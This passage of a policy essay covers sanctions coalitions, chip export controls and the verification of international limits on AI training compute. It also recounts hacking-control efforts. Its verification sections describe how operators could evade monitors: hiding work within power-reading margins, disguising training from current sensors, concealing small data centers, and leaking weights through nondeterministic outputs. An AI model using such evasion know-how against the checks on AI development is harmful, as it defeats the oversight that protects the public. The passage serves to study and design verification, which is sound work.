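Russia has blocked many additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Other members have responded by adopting the same new controls separately. In September 2024 the United States did this for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and let companies export these items without a license to countries that had adopted matching rules. The exemption is a small benefit that any government can get by adopting the controls, and Russia has no vote on it.

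### Three countries and the machines that make chips

American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the market for chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Having so few suppliers makes an embargo much easier to organize than Nordhaus's climate club, but each supplier also has a lot to lose.

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China first, in October 2022, and American manufacturers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their sales. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that they never published. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's second-best machines in September.

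Chinese chipmakers stocked up on equipment in the interval. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. The American, Dutch and Japanese lists did not match, and the Dutch and Japanese governments were reluctant to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese chipmakers had spent $38 billion on equipment from the five biggest suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Most of the purchases were legal, and the committee blamed some of them on differences between the three countries' rules.

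The United States has tried to hold the group together by threatening to regulate its partners' exports itself. The foreign direct product rule, described earlier, would let it regulate many Dutch and Japanese machines because they depend on American technology. When it extended the rule in December 2024, it exempted countries with adequate controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both governments therefore keep control over their exports as long as they restrict enough of them. Congress was still pushing the MATCH Act almost four years after the understanding, which suggests that the gaps were still open and that persuasion alone was not closing them.

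### Do joint sanctions work better?

Early counts of sanctions found that those backed by more countries succeeded no more often, and sometimes less often, even though a larger group would seem able to hurt a target more. Part of the reason may be that governments ask for help mainly in hard cases and settle easy ones alone.

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) asked why other countries join a leading country's sanctions. In 99 postwar cases, they cooperated more when the sanctions were costly to the leading country, which persuaded the others that it would not quit and leave them exposed. They also cooperated more when an international organization had called for sanctions. In 1982 the members of the European Community banned imports from Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory. Several had little interest in the islands, but they had to deal with Britain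 on many other subjects, including the Community's budget.

In a 2000 article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Daniel Drezner tested two explanations for the poor record of joint sanctions. A coalition might fail because its members want different things from the target, or because members back out after promising to take part. The evidence supported the second explanation. Sanctions held up when an international organization held members to their promises, but without one, coalitions weakened after a strong start, and a government could do worse with such allies than alone.

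Navin Bapat and T. Clifton Morgan re-examined the question in 2009 using a newer dataset of 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, which included threatened as well as imposed sanctions. They found that joint sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The older finding may therefore reflect the selection problem described earlier, since a target that faces many countries may give in before the sanctions start.

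The three studies agree more than their main findings suggest, since both Martin and Drezner found that it mattered whether an organization backed the sanctions. But an organization can also give individual members a veto. The EU must renew its main economic sanctions on Russia every six months by unanimous vote, and Hungary repeatedly used this to win concessions.

### Picking off the most exposed member

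A target can exploit the second-order problem by retaliating against only one member. Suppose three countries each gain 4 points from a joint penalty, and the target's retaliation costs one of them 9. The group still gains 3 overall, but that country loses 5 and will want to stop. If the other two each pay it 3, all three gain 1. Such payments would serve the same purpose as the Montreal fund did for poor countries, but blocs seldom arrange them in advance.

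Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and appliances, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, which the United States blacklisted in 2024. On 30 September 2025, the day after Washington extended its blacklist to companies controlled by blacklisted owners, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take the power to block Nexperia's decisions. It cited fears that the company's chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended him.

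On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70 percent of its products. Carmakers could not quickly replace the chips, which cost a few cents each. Honda halted a factory in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned of stoppages. The Dutch government had acted alone, but much of the damage was to other countries' carmakers, whose governments then wanted the dispute settled. After Trump and Xi reached their truce in Busan, China exempted chips for civilian use. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, though the court's ruling against the chief executive stood.

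China got most of what it wanted in about six weeks, without having to outlast the whole EU, because it had a product that it could withhold with little harm to itself and that Europe would find hard to replace. The outcome also depended on a bargain between Washington and Beijing, which neither the Dutch nor the EU controlled.

In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name, and China stopped most imports from Lithuania and pressed other European manufacturers to drop Lithuanian parts. The EU then wrote a law for such cases, the anti-coercion instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. The European Commission can examine whether a foreign country is using trade to force a policy on the EU or a member. The member governments then decide whether it is by qualified majority, meaning 55 percent of them representing 65 percent of the EU's population. If talks fail,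 the EU can respond with tariffs or limits on services, investment and public contracts.

The EU can use its Anti-Coercion Instrument by majority vote, which avoids the single-member veto that weakens its sanctions on Russia. But the procedure can take many months, and the instrument creates no fund to support a targeted country in the meantime. In January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, France's president called for using it. Trump dropped the threat within days, but it is impossible to tell whether the instrument played any part, as is usual with threats.

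### Countries in between

Secondary sanctions penalize third parties for dealing with a sanctioned state. They address leakage by making outsiders choose between two markets, much as Nordhaus's tariff does.

Secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with a target country, can be very effective when the punishing country's market is much larger than the target's. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments wanted their companies to keep trading with Iran, and the EU forbade them to obey the American sanctions. Most companies left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to dollars and American customers. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to process payments without dollars, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. After the United States threatened foreign banks in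 December 2023 with sanctions for financing Russia's arms industry, banks in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates began refusing Russian payments.

Punishing a third country causes resentment because that country has broken no agreement. In August 2025 the United States added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. India called this unfair and pointed out that others were trading with Russia too. China bought more Russian oil than India did and received no such tariff, presumably because it could retaliate more strongly. Governments are unlikely to support a rule that is enforced mainly against countries that cannot retaliate, and each such penalty gives them another reason to build payment systems and supply chains that the punisher cannot reach.

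In principle, both blocs could penalize the same country. A Southeast Asian country that sells electronics to the United States and buys minerals from China could face a penalty whichever bloc's rules it followed. Nordhaus's model has only one club, so it doesn't cover this case. Leakage is also most profitable in countries between the blocs, as the chip rentals and smuggling cases described earlier suggest. These countries lose little by withholding cooperation, and they can ask for something in return for providing it. Combining a penalty with a payment, as the Montreal Protocol does, would probably work better on them than a penalty alone.

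### Retaliation by permission

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gets around the second-order problem by leaving each punishment to the country with the most reason to carry it out. A government that believes another has broken the trade rules first asks for talks, then for a panel of judges. If the offender loses and does not comply, the injured country may raise tariffs on the offender's goods, up to the value of the trade it is losing.

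Barrett gives the example of the US steel tariffs of 2002. The European Union won its case against them, including the appeal, and drew up a list of American goods to tax, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. In December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to start, President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs. Barrett argues that the threat worked because trade is a series of exchanges between pairs of countries, so the EU could hurt the United States without hurting the other members. Withdrawing cooperation on the climate, by contrast, would hurt everyone.

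The system has limits even when it works. The authorized tariffs cover only future losses, so the United States protected its steel industry for 21 months without penalty. Small countries can seldom use their right to retaliate. Ecuador won permission to retaliate against the EU over bananas in 2000, and Antigua won permission against the United States over online gambling in 2013. Neither retaliated, since restricting imports from a much larger economy would mostly have hurt its own consumers.

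A dispute over national security has weakened the WTO further. The trade rules have always let a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country alone decides when this exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia, and ruled that panels may at least check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminum were a security measure.

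The United States appealed those 2022 rulings to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases. The United States had long complained that the body's judges exceeded their powers, and it blocked every new appointment until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to decide a case. Because a ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, the losing country can now block a ruling by appealing. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

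China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for trade judges, and the complaint stalled in talks. Weak enforcement of trade rules also affects clubs of countries that penalize outsiders. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade ban may have broken those rules, although no country ever complained. A club that penalized outsiders today would have less reason to fear a ruling against it, but so would outsiders that retaliated.

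## Can limits on computing power be checked?

A bloc has to detect a breach before it can punish it, alone or with allies. For an AI agreement, the chance of detection depends largely on what the agreement limits. Most proposals limit compute by setting a threshold, a number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) above which governments would ban, declare or monitor a training run.

### Why count chips?

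Training an AI model takes chips, data, algorithms and electricity, and a treaty could limit any of them. But data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy, and electricity has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that governments can account for computing power less intrusively than for the other inputs. Training a large model takes many chips, and thousands of chips in one building need power and cooling that outsiders can notice. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and owners can keep others from using them. Inspectors can count the chips and the operations they perform.

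The most advanced chips also depend on very few suppliers. Besides the Taiwanese factories and ASML, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points to the three firms that make the fast memory these chips need. Four of the proposed international agreements it compares would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table converts limits on computing power into numbers of Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip is assumed to run at 40 percent of its peak speed, a common rate in large training runs, and to draw about one kilowatt, including power for the equipment around it.

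| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW |

The strictest limit is harder to police than the loosest because a cheat has to hide only a thousandth as many chips to break it. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so negotiators would probably have to adopt stricter limits over time.

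Large groups of AI chips only partly fit Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where checking is both necessary and too revealing. It is fairly easy to tell a building with 30,000 chips from a warehouse, but harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same rack can train a forbidden model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Integration is also high, because the chips handle trade secrets, private messages and perhaps military work.

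Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, but a calculation may leave none once someone deletes the files. Inspectors therefore need a record made while the calculation is running, and a way to check that record without reading the secrets in it.

### Four questions and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that each party declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it used them for. The other side then has to answer four questions:

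- Did the declared results come from the declared work? A company might report training a harmless model while training something else.
- Does the declared work follow the rules? A company might honestly report a run that was too large, or skip a required safety test.
- Do the declarations account for everything that the known data centers did?
- Are there any hidden data centers, or large collections of chips spread over many places?

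A country that cheats will choose the violation least likely to be discovered. If the yearly chance of discovery is 90 percent for three of these and 10 percent for hidden data centers, then q in the earlier model is 10 percent. That is enough to deter cheating that brings a modest gain, but far too low to deter cheating that brings a lasting lead.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Each could in principle answer all four questions, so using several would provide backup if one failed.

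| Layer | How it would work | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they run | Chips that both sides trust, since researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Software to match the data to the declared work; the strongest versions need redesigned network hardware |
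| Power and other sensors | Meters show how hard the chips worked, while trusted computers repeat samples of declared work | Good estimates of the power each kind of work should use, and the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Certainty that enough employees know about a violation and will speak |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | A reliable way to detect rehearsed lies |
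| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Evidence that other countries can check |

Governments could fairly quickly set up the three layers that rely on people. According to the paper, cheaters could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centers the problem most likely to become unsolvable as limits get lower. New chips are easier to track. Governments could register each one at the factory, and inspectors could follow random samples to the data center and then to the scrapyard.

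Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but they estimate that about a million are unaccounted for. If those were all as powerful as an H100 and in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Smugglers presumably took some of them to China.

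Satellites can find the biggest sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, and at that size it usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In one test, image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four.

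Based on the table above, a cheat could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at a site too small to stand out in satellite images. Electricity records would be little help in finding it, because many ordinary businesses use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government might even be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult.

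Outsiders can learn a good deal about a site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated in November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and data on chip supply and efficiency. At the speed assumed above, the site could complete about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. These figures can show that a site is able to break a limit, but not whether it has done so.

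### Checking where a chip is

If a chip is registered at one address, a government can check from a distance whether it is still nearby. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with its own secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If the round trip takes four thousandths of a second, the chip is probably no more than 400 kilometers away. Each server's measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip should be where the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

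Delaying the reply makes a chip seem farther away, so a slow connection can make an honest owner look suspicious. To make a chip seem closer than it is, a cheater needs the chip's secret key, control of one of the servers, or a faster connection than the check allows for. Measurements can also be wrong. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 measuring points gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong, and the software discarded the result.

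*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that chipmakers could develop the necessary software for under $1 million and run a network of servers for $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The check works only on chips that are installed and connected, so it cannot track shipments in transit. If a chip stops responding, someone has to investigate whether it is broken, switched off or stolen.

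Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5 percent of a company's chips have been moved elsewhere, a request for 59 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample size needed hardly changes whether the company owns 5,000 chips or 500,000. The burden should be small, since one study of 1,056 chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

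Inspectors can also visit sites, but they need to test the equipment. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the dummy servers carried real-looking labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now fake a live feed, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors give unpredictable instructions during the call, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

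### Accounting for what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to detect undeclared work. A meter on the power cable has the advantage that the operator's software can't change its readings, because it sits outside the chip. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone reveal little about how much work a chip did. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the precision of the numbers being processed.

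Even if inspectors know which number format the declared work used, its energy use can range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Inspectors must therefore accept any reading up to the high end of that range. If the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, a cheat who ran it at the low end would have 0.42 × 1.09, or about 0.46, picojoules left over per operation of capacity. Hidden operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the cheat could add hidden work equal to 90 percent of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about the power used by idle chips and other overhead raises this to 116 percent. The total can pass 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster number format than the one used to measure capacity.

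In the worst case, where everything favors the cheat at once, hidden work could use nearly 100 percent of capacity. In an actual test, a team hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without drawing more power than honest work might have used. If inspectors can repeat the declared work on their own chips at a known clock speed, the worst case falls to 34 percent. It falls to 5.9 percent if they can also assume that the hidden work resembles a real AI model and that the chip was never idle and cold. But nobody can yet reliably observe the clock speed from outside, and without it the worst case stays near 100 percent.

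Even 5.9 percent of the output of a site with 100,000 chips would match that of 5,900 chips, more than enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The measurements came from individual chips, so a whole data center may behave differently.

Sensors do better at identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, and each update leaves a recognizable pattern in the chip's electrical current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98 percent across nine types of chip,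 but used the chips' own readings, which an operator might falsify.

Both teams then tried to disguise training as other work. The software still caught most attempts, but in the hardest case the detection rate fell to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48 and 88 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test, which looked for individual weight updates, brought Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate back to at least 98 percent.

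Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained software only on supply-current recordings of permitted work and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. But if an operator slipped a little training into the original recordings, the software could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, and a quick test with known training did not always expose the failure. The experiments used one chip and a small model, and did not include an operator who adapts to the detector.

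The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. As in the earlier model, alarms this frequent would wreck an agreement if each one counted as evidence of cheating. Inspectors could instead look for many chips raising alarms together for days, since a large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks.

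Inspectors could also monitor the data leaving a data center, since secretly training a model is of limited use if its weights cannot get out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would compute a short fingerprint of everything that passes and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, who could later ask to check samples of the original data. It would also scramble the timing and spare fields of messages, where an operator could otherwise hide information.

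The biggest remaining gap is in the AI's own answers. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results, and a cheat could hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, at worst, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They think engineers can shrink this gap by making models give exactly repeatable results, which some developers have already done. The device is still only a design, and the team expects a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

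### Following one training run through the checks

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires safety tests for any above 10²⁵. A company in Bloc B plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵, which would take 20,000 H100s about 72 days. Bloc A wants to check the run, but the company wants to keep its data and weights secret.

Before training starts, the company declares the site, the chips' serial numbers and the amount of computing it plans to use, about 1.45 million chip-days. Inspectors check a random sample of the chips and install sensors and network taps that both blocs have examined.

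During training, the company saves a copy of the unfinished weights about every ten minutes, dividing the run into some 10,000 intervals. It keeps the copies, the data and the code, and gives Bloc A a cryptographic commitment for each interval, which is a short string computed from the files. Any change to the files would change the string, and nobody can reconstruct the files from the string. The company therefore cannot change its records later without being caught, even though Bloc A has not seen them. Equipment that both sides trust has to produce the strings, or the company could compute them from invented files.

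After training, Bloc A picks 300 of the 10,000 intervals at random. The company sends the files for those intervals to a neutral data center, which both blocs build, maintain and guard. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes such a center to run sensitive checks without letting either side see the other's data. The center's computers first confirm that the files match the strings. Then they repeat the training for each interval and compare the result with the next saved copy.

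If 1 percent of the intervals were false, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Repeating 3 percent of the run would take about 43,000 chip-days, or 600 chips working for 72 days. Detecting rarer false entries takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect false entries in 0.1 percent of the records with 96 percent confidence. The checks also have to allow for small differences between runs and test for results faked without doing the work.

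The neutral center then counts the operations, runs the safety tests on the finished model, and reports only whether the company passed. Inspectors compare the declared 1.45 million chip-days with the sensor records. If the chips appear to have done 1.6 million chip-days of work, the company has to explain the difference.

None of this would reveal a second data center that the company never declared, but employees might. Insiders exposed Iraq's electromagnets and the Soviet biological program. Many people work on large AI models, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The paper suggests rewards, anonymous reports and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government cannot easily cut off contact. Employee reports may become less effective as AI takes over more of the work,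 because a cheat will need fewer people. A small, carefully chosen team may also keep quiet.

### What could governments check today?

In 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed how well governments could check compliance with several kinds of AI agreement, both then and after five years of serious work. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious work |
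|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centers | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work that data centers do | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training runs belongs in the fourth row. Progress since then has been narrow. The sensor tests worked well on single chips, but the network device exists only on paper, and the trials described here did not cover a whole data center. The five-year estimate assumes political will and major investment, and the five years begin only when governments start the work.

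Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop monitoring devices separate from the chips in as little as several months of focused effort. New security features inside chips would take years, because manufacturers have to design new chips and customers have to replace their old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that replacement alone would take more than a year.

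Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project with the AI developer Anthropic to test AI models. Harack and colleagues therefore think verification could start quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more sceptical, noting that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in the related security features of Intel and AMD processors. I think the doubts matter more here, because a feature that stops ordinary hackers may not stop a government that is willing to spend billions and would have the chips in its own buildings.

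### Distrust, dispersal and secrecy

Each bloc would have reason to distrust the other's chips. An American inspector could not be sure that a Huawei chip keeps accurate records, and a Chinese inspector would have the same worry about an Nvidia chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s with trusted chips would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

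Separate monitoring devices avoid much of this problem. They can be simple and be made with older manufacturing methods, and both sides can take random samples apart. Cankaya and colleagues' design also lets each side watch the other's equipment. Passive splitters in the optical cables give the company a copy of every fingerprint sent to the inspectors, so it can check that nothing else is sent with them.

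Developers can also train a model across several data centers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days could use 32 sites with 1,000 chips each, none of which would stand out in a satellite image. Harack and colleagues assume that this will reduce efficiency only slightly, so small data centers would need checking as well as large ones. Registries and sensors are better suited to this than satellites because they track individual chips. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that splitting a run among cloud providers is detectable if each provider can tell training from other work. This wouldn't detect training on chips that an organization runs itself, or on gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as capable as AI chips. A registry would have a gap unless it included gaming chips, which would mean covering millions of private owners.

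Military data centers are a harder political problem because armed forces are unlikely to let rivals inspect computers used for intelligence or weapons. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers built in containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to secret locations. Monitoring would have to continue without revealing those locations, which rules out the signal-delay check. Exempting military sites would be simpler but would give cheats an obvious place to break the agreement. A compromise would exempt a fixed number of chips. With 3,000 exempt H100s, for example, an army could perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days, so this would suit only an agreement with a higher limit.

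The neutral data center is meant to ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But someone still has to choose the tests, and a dishonest tester could use them to try to extract secrets. If the center were in one bloc's territory, the other bloc would also worry about what might happen to its files if the agreement collapsed.

Lists of data centers are also sensitive because an enemy could use them to choose targets in a war. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that governments can protect sites or deter attacks on them. Large data centers are already hard to hide, so declaring them reveals fairly little. The bombing of Iran's inspected nuclear sites may make governments more reluctant to declare smaller data centers, which satellites cannot find.

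## What can be checked when the thing limited is software?

Inspectors can track chips, but a finished model is only a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. Training the model may have taken tens of thousands of chips, but two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run it.

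Past arms control relied on things that outsiders could measure. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable measurement shows what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to read a model's abilities from its weights, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that most experts would accept.

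Software also has many uses. A thief can use a program to break into a network, and the network's owner can use the same program to find its weak points. This is one reason hacking tools fall in the "dead zone" described earlier. Governments have still tried to limit hacking and its tools.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

For years Chinese hackers stole trade secrets from American companies. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced one large campaign to a unit of the Chinese army, and in 2014 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in such hacking. That summer, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use it. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official to negotiate because sanctions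 would have overshadowed Xi Jinping's coming visit to Washington.

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable. Officials would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015). The pledge included no inspections or procedure for judging a breach. Obama said he would watch whether actions followed, and that he could still impose sanctions.

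At first the pledge seemed to work. The security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, was tracking 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them at American organizations. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

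But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it partly to Xi's reorganization of the army, which put hacking under tighter central control, and to his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own ends. It also credited public exposure and American pressure. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, emphasized the exposure, the indictments and the threat of sanctions, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). One skeptic thought the sample was too small to show a trend, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*.

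Segal and Laskai also raise the possibility that China moved its hacking from army hackers who were easy to detect to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency. A fall in the number of discovered break-ins could therefore mean that hackers have stopped or that they have become better at hiding.

Later charges fit that explanation. In December 2018 American prosecutors indicted two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. One of the campaigns they described began in 2014 or earlier, about when FireEye's count started to fall. The hackers allegedly broke into companies that manage other companies' computers, and through them reached clients in at least 12 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*. If the allegations are true, major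 theft continued throughout the pledge's most successful period.

In an early 2018 trade report that helped lead to tariffs, the United States had already accused China of breaking its 2015 pledge on espionage (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (Bloomberg 2018), but he also said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically (Reuters, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). Britain accused China of breaking a separate agreement between the two countries (Arab News, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*).

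China may never have meant to stop hacking, only to avoid getting caught. Segal and Laskai's other explanation is that the trade war gave China less reason to honor the pledge. In terms of the earlier model, China gained from keeping the pledge as long as it held off American penalties. Once the United States was imposing tariffs and restricting Chinese investment for many reasons at once, China had less to lose by going back to hacking.

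Even perfect detection would not always have shown whether a theft broke the pledge, because the pledge banned theft only for commercial purposes. FireEye found hackers collecting files on navigation software, which could help an army or a manufacturer. Investigators could see what the hackers took but could not tell who would use it.

### Defining forbidden software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, tried to limit hacking tools rather than hacking itself. After the Arab Spring of 2011, activists showed that governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to control exports of such software (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

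The members defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or alters a program's normal course so that the program follows outside instructions. They required licenses for tools that create, deliver or operate this software and for the know-how to develop it, but not for the software itself, apparently so that researchers could exchange samples of malicious code.

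Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that ordinary security products work the same way as the intrusion software the Arrangement defines. Programmers use a Microsoft library called Detours to repair or monitor software while it runs, which it does by altering the software's normal course. An early personal firewall for Windows installed itself in the same way. Researchers also find flaws by writing programs that generate attacks automatically, and the controls covered those programs. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends out a user's data, because surveillance requires that step.

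In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control and received almost 300 comments, many warning that they could cripple legitimate research. It dropped the proposal and asked the other members to change the text. Any change needed the agreement of all 41 members, and in 2016 the group refused the main American requests, according to SecurityWeek.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted narrower wording. The control now covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, but exempts basic updates and the exchange of know-how to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States issued its own version only in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) allows exports to most countries without a license, unless the seller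 knows or has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission. Like the 2015 pledge, the American rule depends on purpose, which is the hardest thing to check.

Export controls on spyware have created records of sales and made prosecutions possible, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025). But Bromley and Maletta also found 188 makers of surveillance tools in 31 countries, about a third of them outside the 43 countries that have promised to use export controls against abuse. Sellers can also deliver software over the internet, and smaller governments may lack the digital forensics to detect it. About 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools, according to British intelligence figures that Panagiotopoulos (2026) cites.

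### How better algorithms empty a limit

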